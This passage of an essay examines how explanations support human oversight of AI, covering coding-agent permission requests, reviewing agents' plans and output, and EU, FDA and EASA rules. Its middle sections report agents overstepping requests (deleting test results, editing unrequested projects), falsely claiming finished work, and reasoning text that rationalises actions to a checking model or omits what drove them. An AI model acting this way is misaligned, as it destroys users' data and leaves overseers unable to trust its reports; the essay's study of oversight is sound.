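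The testers were not working on their own files and had nothing to lose, so people may well be more careful at work. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different testers, and those who had reached 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Even so, people would have to catch dangerous commands several times as often in real work for their approval to be a dependable safeguard.

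Many users avoid approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists automatic approval as a factor in 80 of its 290 reports, and notes that these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

People's descriptions of their own habits are more reassuring than the experiment's results. In Salerno's survey, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. Thirty-two per cent said they check which file the request names, and 25 per cent said they concentrate on the command or title. Someone who checks only the file name would see "data/runs" in the deletion request and have to remember what was in it.

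Care in reviewing an agent's code did not carry over to approving its actions. In Wu's survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others, and the difference was not significant. Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of those who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who were not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These results are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, but the results give little reason to think that a general warning would help.

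Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file together, were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to live systems without checking them closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to check such actions, although careful code review in general was not linked to closer checking. The researchers propose that agents show in advance which files or resources an action will touch and what it will change, and afterwards keep a record that is as easy to review as a diff. They offer the idea that such previews would improve decisions, and not just confidence, as a hypothesis for others to test.

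### Reviewing the plan

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. A plan arrives before any work is done and describes the job in terms close to the user's own goal, so it is probably easier to judge than a single command late in a long series. However, users may reject a plan because they spotted an error or because they prefer another approach. To conclude that plans help users catch errors, one would also need to know how many bad plans they accepted.

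A plan also cannot cover what nobody foresaw. The plan to repair the build would not have included deleting test results, because the disk was not yet full. The developer could have set a limit in advance, such as "delete only files that have a backup", but people seem reluctant to commit to such rules.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automatic reviewer. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

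The people who set rules stopped 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who approved everything one at a time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 went ahead because the user approved them when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show why these users approved more.

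The group with four rules each had 35 members, who together faced 245 unrequested actions and let about 60 per cent through. By that measure, the people asked to approve every action stopped roughly 60 per cent, against 13.6 per cent for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read descriptions of everyday actions, had only 18 to judge, and had reason to refuse more than a third of them. The two studies are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that people can do much better when requests are few and concern things they understand.

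An agent could also highlight the parts of a plan it is least sure about. In the vehicle experiments, the label "somewhat confident" did not help people find the error, and there is no obvious reason it would work better on a plan. It would be more useful for the agent to state its assumption, for example, "I have taken 'old' to mean unused since March." The user can correct that in a few seconds. In Wu's survey, 57 per cent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result. Both findings are about what people prefer, and people who want a checkpoint may still approve a mistake when they reach it.

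### Reviewing the finished work

At the end of a long job, the user often has a large change to read and a short summary that says, sometimes wrongly, that the job is complete. In Wu's survey, 41 per cent of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39 per cent often got output that was plausible but wrong. Fifty-one per cent found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69 per cent agreed that reading line by line cannot keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

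Automatic tests help reviewers keep up with the volume of agents' code, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people score their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

A summary that helps the user decide would list any unfinished parts of the request, tests that failed or never ran, and changes nobody asked for. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. A list of changed projects would have revealed the problem, but a list of permissions would not have, because the agent stayed within them.

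The summary also has to cover effects outside the code, such as the deleted test results. For those, the user needs a record of the agent's actions. Fifty-eight per cent of Salerno's respondents wanted a lasting record of this kind, but only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu's survey kept or audited one.

### The agent's written reasons

While it works, an agent often displays text in which the model reasons about what to do next. This text seems like the ideal explanation because it is in ordinary language and appears beside the action. In Salerno's survey, 67 per cent of respondents said they check the reasoning or logs, although 42 per cent sometimes cut this short or skip it because of limited time, fatigue or the amount of text.

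Reading the agent's reasoning text more carefully would not fully solve the problem. When MYCIN listed the rules behind a diagnosis, those rules were the calculation. A language model produces both its reasoning text and its action by a calculation inside a neural network, and the text may leave out whatever determined the action. Some of the work may never be written down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, investigate how long a task models can complete with no written reasoning. They point out that if models can do a great deal this way, neither developers nor monitoring software could easily understand a model's motives from what it writes. The text on the screen may also be incomplete for simpler reasons. Salerno and colleagues note that it is not necessarily the model's full reasoning, and one interviewee saw it disappear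 once the final answer arrived.

The text can also persuade. When Anthropic built its automatic check, it removed the agent's messages from what the checking model reads, because they might contain rationalisations such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". When the company tried leaving in both the messages and the output of the agent's tools, the checking model did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

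This is limited evidence about people because the reader was another model, the set contained only 52 actions, and the company changed two things at once. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. Still, doctors have also been more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when a language model wrote the reasons for it, so there is no good reason to assume that users of agents are immune.

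In the build example, suppose the agent writes that the runs folder "contains only temporary files". The developer cannot tell from this whether the agent opened the files or guessed from the folder's name. Ordinary software, however, can read the folder's size, the files' dates and the lack of a backup from the disk without relying on the model. A request should show those facts separately from the model's reasons. It should still include the reasons, because a bad one can reveal a misunderstanding. For example, a developer who reads "the user no longer needs the March results" knows at once that something is wrong. A good reason is much weaker evidence that the action is safe.

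### Letting the user ask

If it is hard to choose what to show users, the designer could let them ask for what they want to know. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this with a system that detects attacks on the networks of uninhabited aircraft. The 57 participants all had experience with AI or machine learning. Each audited 20 alerts and recorded a judgment before and after using the interface. The system was right about 14 of the alerts and wrong about 6, but the participants did not know this.

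A third of the participants saw only the system's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals, charts of how each input generally affects the result, and a tool for changing an input to see how the result changes. The rest could get the same evidence by typing questions to a language model, which also suggested questions.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
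|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, by own rating | Not compared | 3.68 | 3.78 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | Not compared | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| Trust | Not compared | 4.20 | 4.23 |
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| System right, first judgment wrong: changed to the right answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| System wrong, first judgment right: changed to the wrong answer | 43% | 71% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

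Both interfaces made people more accurate than the verdict alone did. But the system was right on 70 per cent of the alerts, so anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 per cent. People who could ask questions did hardly better than that. They corrected their own mistakes about as often as the dashboard group, and gave up right answers more often.

The difference between the two interfaces is less certain than it looks in the table. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences among all three groups, but report no separate test of conversation against dashboard. There were 19 people in each group, and they varied a great deal. Each person could abandon a right answer on at most six alerts, or fewer if they had misjudged some at first. The gap between 71 and 89 per cent could therefore be due to chance. The participants were also not drone operators, and they were auditing past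 incidents, not responding to one under way. The experiment supports only the conclusion that conversation did not make people better at catching errors, and may have made them worse.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the system's advice easier to accept without checking the data. The content of the answers may be another reason. The language model matched each question to one of four kinds: how an input generally affects the result, why the system gave this verdict, what would have changed it, and what would happen if an input were different. All four are about the detection system, and the chat had no tool for answering an operator who wanted to know whether a faulty radio could have caused the same readings, or what to do about the aircraft. Even with a chat, users could choose only the order in which they saw content the designers had selected.

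People would still have to know what to ask, even if better information were available. A developer who believes that the whole data folder is backed up every night has no reason to ask whether the March results are. If they do ask, and the agent answers from the same guess that led it to propose the deletion, its answer will repeat the mistake. The agent therefore has to check the disk and state in its request that the backup is missing, before anyone asks.

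## Rules that require explanations people can use

The designers of a coding agent decide what its users see in a permission request. In medicine, aviation and several other fields, regulators also influence what AI systems show their users. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets requirements for high-risk systems in many industries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers programs that advise healthcare professionals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024) describes what pilots and air traffic controllers need from AI.

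| | EU AI Act | FDA guidance | EASA concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the user? | The deployer, usually an organisation, and the people who oversee the system for it | A healthcare professional | The end user, such as a pilot, controller or maintenance engineer |
| What must they be able to do? | Interpret the output, override it and stop the system | Review the basis of a recommendation without relying primarily on it | Judge whether a decision or action is appropriate, and carry out their task |
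| What information do they need? | Purpose, accuracy, limits, known risks and help with interpretation | Intended use, patients, inputs, method, validation, and what is known and unknown about this patient | Goals, context, reasons and sources, with suitable detail and timing |
| How do developers show compliance? | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment before sale | They judge for themselves whether the software is exempt, and the FDA can disagree | Evidence to the authority during approval |
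| Status in late 2026 | In force, but the main high-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Final guidance, not binding | Guidance, with formal rules in preparation |

### Deployers and overseers under the AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also describe any technical means of explaining an output, but only "where applicable". Under this wording, a system could comply without explaining individual outputs,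 as long as deployers can interpret them in some other way.

The deployer is usually an organisation, so a hospital could receive complete instructions that its nurses never see. Similarly, most of the clinicians interviewed about the Epic sepsis model had never found its list of factors.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables these people to:

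- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state

The list covers understanding and rejecting the output, but not finding a better action afterwards. A ship's officer who overrides a proposed turn still has to choose another one before the ships meet.

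Another objection is that the item on automation bias requires that people can stay aware of the tendency, not that they rely on the system less. Knowing about the risks did not make developers more careful when they approved coding agents' actions. The duty also falls on the provider, who can add a warning but cannot stop a deployer from giving each employee too many cases to check.

Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, these are meant to turn the legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. For example, a standard could specify how to test whether overseers interpret a score correctly.

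Those standards were not ready in time, which was one reason for postponing the requirements. Articles 13 and 14 were originally due to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

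These articles don't cover several of the systems in earlier sections. Aircraft, cars and ships' equipment have their own safety laws, and the AI Act only requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed rules under those laws. The list of high-risk uses also excludes financial fraud detection, so Article 14 would probably not help the merchant's analysts.

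### The person affected by the decision

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the AI system's operator. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a system with a listed use to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, are exempt.

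Suppose a bank's credit model advises against a loan because the applicant has been in her job for only three months. The bank's loan officer and the applicant need different things from an explanation:

| | Loan officer (Articles 13 and 14) | Applicant (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|
| When they need it | Before the decision | After the decision |
| What they must decide | Whether to follow the advice | Whether to correct the bank's data, challenge the refusal or apply again later |
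| What would help | That the model cannot see her permanent contract or her ten years in the same profession | That a model scored her application, and that her short time in the job counted heavily against her |

A counterfactual such as "the model would have advised approval after twelve months in the job" would help the applicant plan, but it gives the officer little evidence about whether the advice is sound today. An explanation written for the applicant also comes too late to prevent a bad decision, although a successful challenge may reverse it.

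The applicant may already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* reports that the EU's highest court treated a credit score as a decision in itself in a case where another company relied heavily on the score in deciding about a contract. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

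A bank that wants to show that a person really made a decision may have to give up some of the savings from its decision software. According to Cutter, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, but such software often saves money by reducing the time or skill that people need. A loan officer who has two minutes per application may not review it well enough to satisfy the privacy law or the applicant.

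The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than that of the other two. According to Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is doubtful how far anyone can use the right to an explanation before December 2027. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. For now, an applicant could have the right without knowing that such a system was involved.

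### A recommendation that a clinician can review

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the FDA regulates a medical program at all. Software for diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
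2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It is intended to enable that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them.

A program that reads chest X-rays, like the model in the study of breathing failure, fails the first criterion however good its explanations are. For other programs, the fourth criterion is often the hardest to meet. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also present relevant information about the particular patient, including what is unknown, according to *FDA Clinical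 Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* by Katten, another law firm.

The last item is the most useful to a clinician making a decision. Suppose a program suggests a second blood-pressure drug for a man with kidney disease, and the choice of drug depends on how well his kidneys work. His doctor can learn from a description of the algorithm that the program uses the latest kidney test, but a note that this patient's latest test is 14 months old lets the doctor know to repeat it before prescribing.

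The doctor in this example can wait a day for the result, but a clinician treating sepsis often cannot. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA placed software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption, reasoning that people are more likely to over-rely on a program when they have too little time to consider other information. Critics thought the FDA read too much into the third criterion, which only requires the software to support a professional.

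The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision moved the time limit to the fourth criterion, on the ground that a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical. Covington thinks this technically meets the objection but leaves the FDA's overall approach unchanged. An article in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that at least one passage still applies the time limit to the third criterion, perhaps by oversight.

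The new position makes more sense than the old one, because a shortage of time affects whether a person can review advice, not whether the software supports them. But Covington points out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". A designer can guess that a decision due in minutes is time-critical and one due in weeks is not, but a decision due by the end of a shift could be either. Covington also criticises the guidance for omitting AI and tools for patients. The second omission is partly due to the law, whose exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA says its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

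The revision also relaxed a rule that exempt software had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other criteria. Someone who agrees with Miller that people fixate on a recommendation will see this as a step backwards. But the old rule may not have offered much protection, since radiologists often followed a wrong diagnosis when it came first on a list of five. A list helps if the clinician compares the options, which neither version of the rule can ensure.

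### Operational explainability for crews and controllers

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who needs them. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need details of how a model works internally. End users need what EASA calls operational explainability, which is understandable information about how the system reached its result, in a form suited to the operation.

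The need for explanations also depends on how much the AI does. EASA considers its existing interface design rules sufficient for a system that only improves what a pilot already sees, for example by detecting nearby traffic better. Its specific guidance on explanations starts with systems that help people decide, such as an assistant that recommends where to divert a flight.

EASA lists numbered objectives for such a system and, for many of them, an "anticipated means of compliance" that describes how a developer might meet the objective. Objective EXP-11 requires clear and unambiguous explanations. Its means of compliance sets the same three conditions as the pump example: the user must perceive the explanation correctly and understand it in the context of the task, and the explanation must support the user's action.

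Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that it might include the system's goal, the contextual facts it considered, its reasoning, any trade-offs and the sources of its data. Suppose a passenger falls ill and an assistant recommends an airport 30 minutes away instead of one 20 minutes away. The captain could judge this recommendation from a short message: "Goal: shortest time to hospital. The nearer airport is 50 minutes from a hospital by road; this one is 10. Weather report: 40 minutes old." The passenger would reach a hospital in 40 minutes instead of 70. The captain can also see from the age of the weather report that the weather needs checking.

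**Level of detail.** Under EXP-13, developers should match the amount of detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. An expert may need less detail than a novice, and someone in a hurry needs a short explanation. EASA also suggests that people who trust the system may accept less detail than those who do not. Adjusting detail to trust would make explanations more acceptable, but it could also weaken a safeguard, because people may already check a reliable aid less closely, as the vehicle experiments suggested. A crew that trusts an assistant too much may need a more prominent warning about its limits.

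EXP-15 requires developers to decide when an explanation will be available, and EXP-16 requires that users can ask for more. Some explanation is given in training. EASA calls this latent explainability because crews use it later to interpret what the system does. During the operation, crews should get information before any action that affects the flight. For example, if an AI system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs.

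EASA's advice on urgent situations is not entirely consistent. Under EXP-13, it recommends concise explanations when time is critical, but under EXP-15 and EXP-16 it sees no need for or benefit from real-time explanations in such situations. The two positions are compatible if the concise explanation describes the hazard, as in the driving experiments, and not the system's reasoning.

EXP-17 requires developers to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA proposes no means of showing this, so one project had to work out its own. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes a simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents direct air traffic. The simulator presents the agents' plans as the flight strips that controllers use, and experts assess the plans much as they would a trainee's. This is a practical way to find bad plans, but controllers can judge only whether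 a plan is sensible, not whether the agent will follow it or chose it for the reasons it displays, so somebody also has to compare the plans with the recorded instructions.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA based its rulemaking on the 2024 concept paper. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. When the consultation opened, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue this second proposal in 2026.

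In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper for comment, adding systems that operate with the human user at a distance or absent (EASA, 2026). What needs explaining changes when the user is remote, because a remote supervisor may have to understand a situation from the beginning before deciding whether to override the system.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to the direction of the rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how the system reaches a decision. It also warns that an AI system may produce a made-up answer when used outside the conditions it was built for, without alerting the user.

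EASA replies in the same article that it limits how critical a function AI may perform and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. It calls operational explainability a key way to ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can step in safely. The concept paper also requires that users learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19). These measures address the pilots' concern about hidden limits better than their concern about authority. At EASA's second level of AI, a system may choose and carry out actions while the end user keeps full oversight and can override it. The association rejects that arrangement even if the explanations are good.

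### Do the rules require better decisions?

None of the three sets a general requirement to show that people decide better with an explanation than without one. The AI Act requires providers to test that a high-risk system performs consistently for its purpose, and to document their assessment of the measures that help people oversee it and interpret its output. A provider could include a user study in that assessment, but the Act does not require one. For most listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

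The US exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable, so a developer can qualify without measuring whether doctors catch its errors. The validation results that the FDA wants disclosed are mainly about the algorithm. Software that fails the criteria counts as a medical device, and the FDA may then ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. An explanation can therefore exempt a developer from supplying that evidence. This would be reasonable if people who could review a recommendation reliably caught its mistakes, but the physicians who checked CORA's citations often missed them.

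EASA comes closest to asking about decisions, because EXP-12 defines relevance by what a person can do with an explanation. Aviation also has an established practice of evaluating flight-deck designs with pilots, which developers could extend to explanations. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recognises that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. But its explainability objectives include no measure of success, such as the share of wrong diversion suggestions that a crew should reject.

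Regulators have some reason to ask for information instead of results. An inspector can check a disclosure before a product goes on sale, but the quality of people's decisions also depends on training, staffing and workload, which the developer does not control. Measuring that quality precisely is also expensive, as the fraud experiments showed.

A much smaller test can reveal a large failure. If 20 pilots each judged four wrong recommendations to divert and accepted 60 of the 80, an authority could conclude without a precise estimate that the pilots were a poor safeguard against the system's errors. To find out whether the explanations helped at all, it would also need to test pilots who saw the same recommendations without them.
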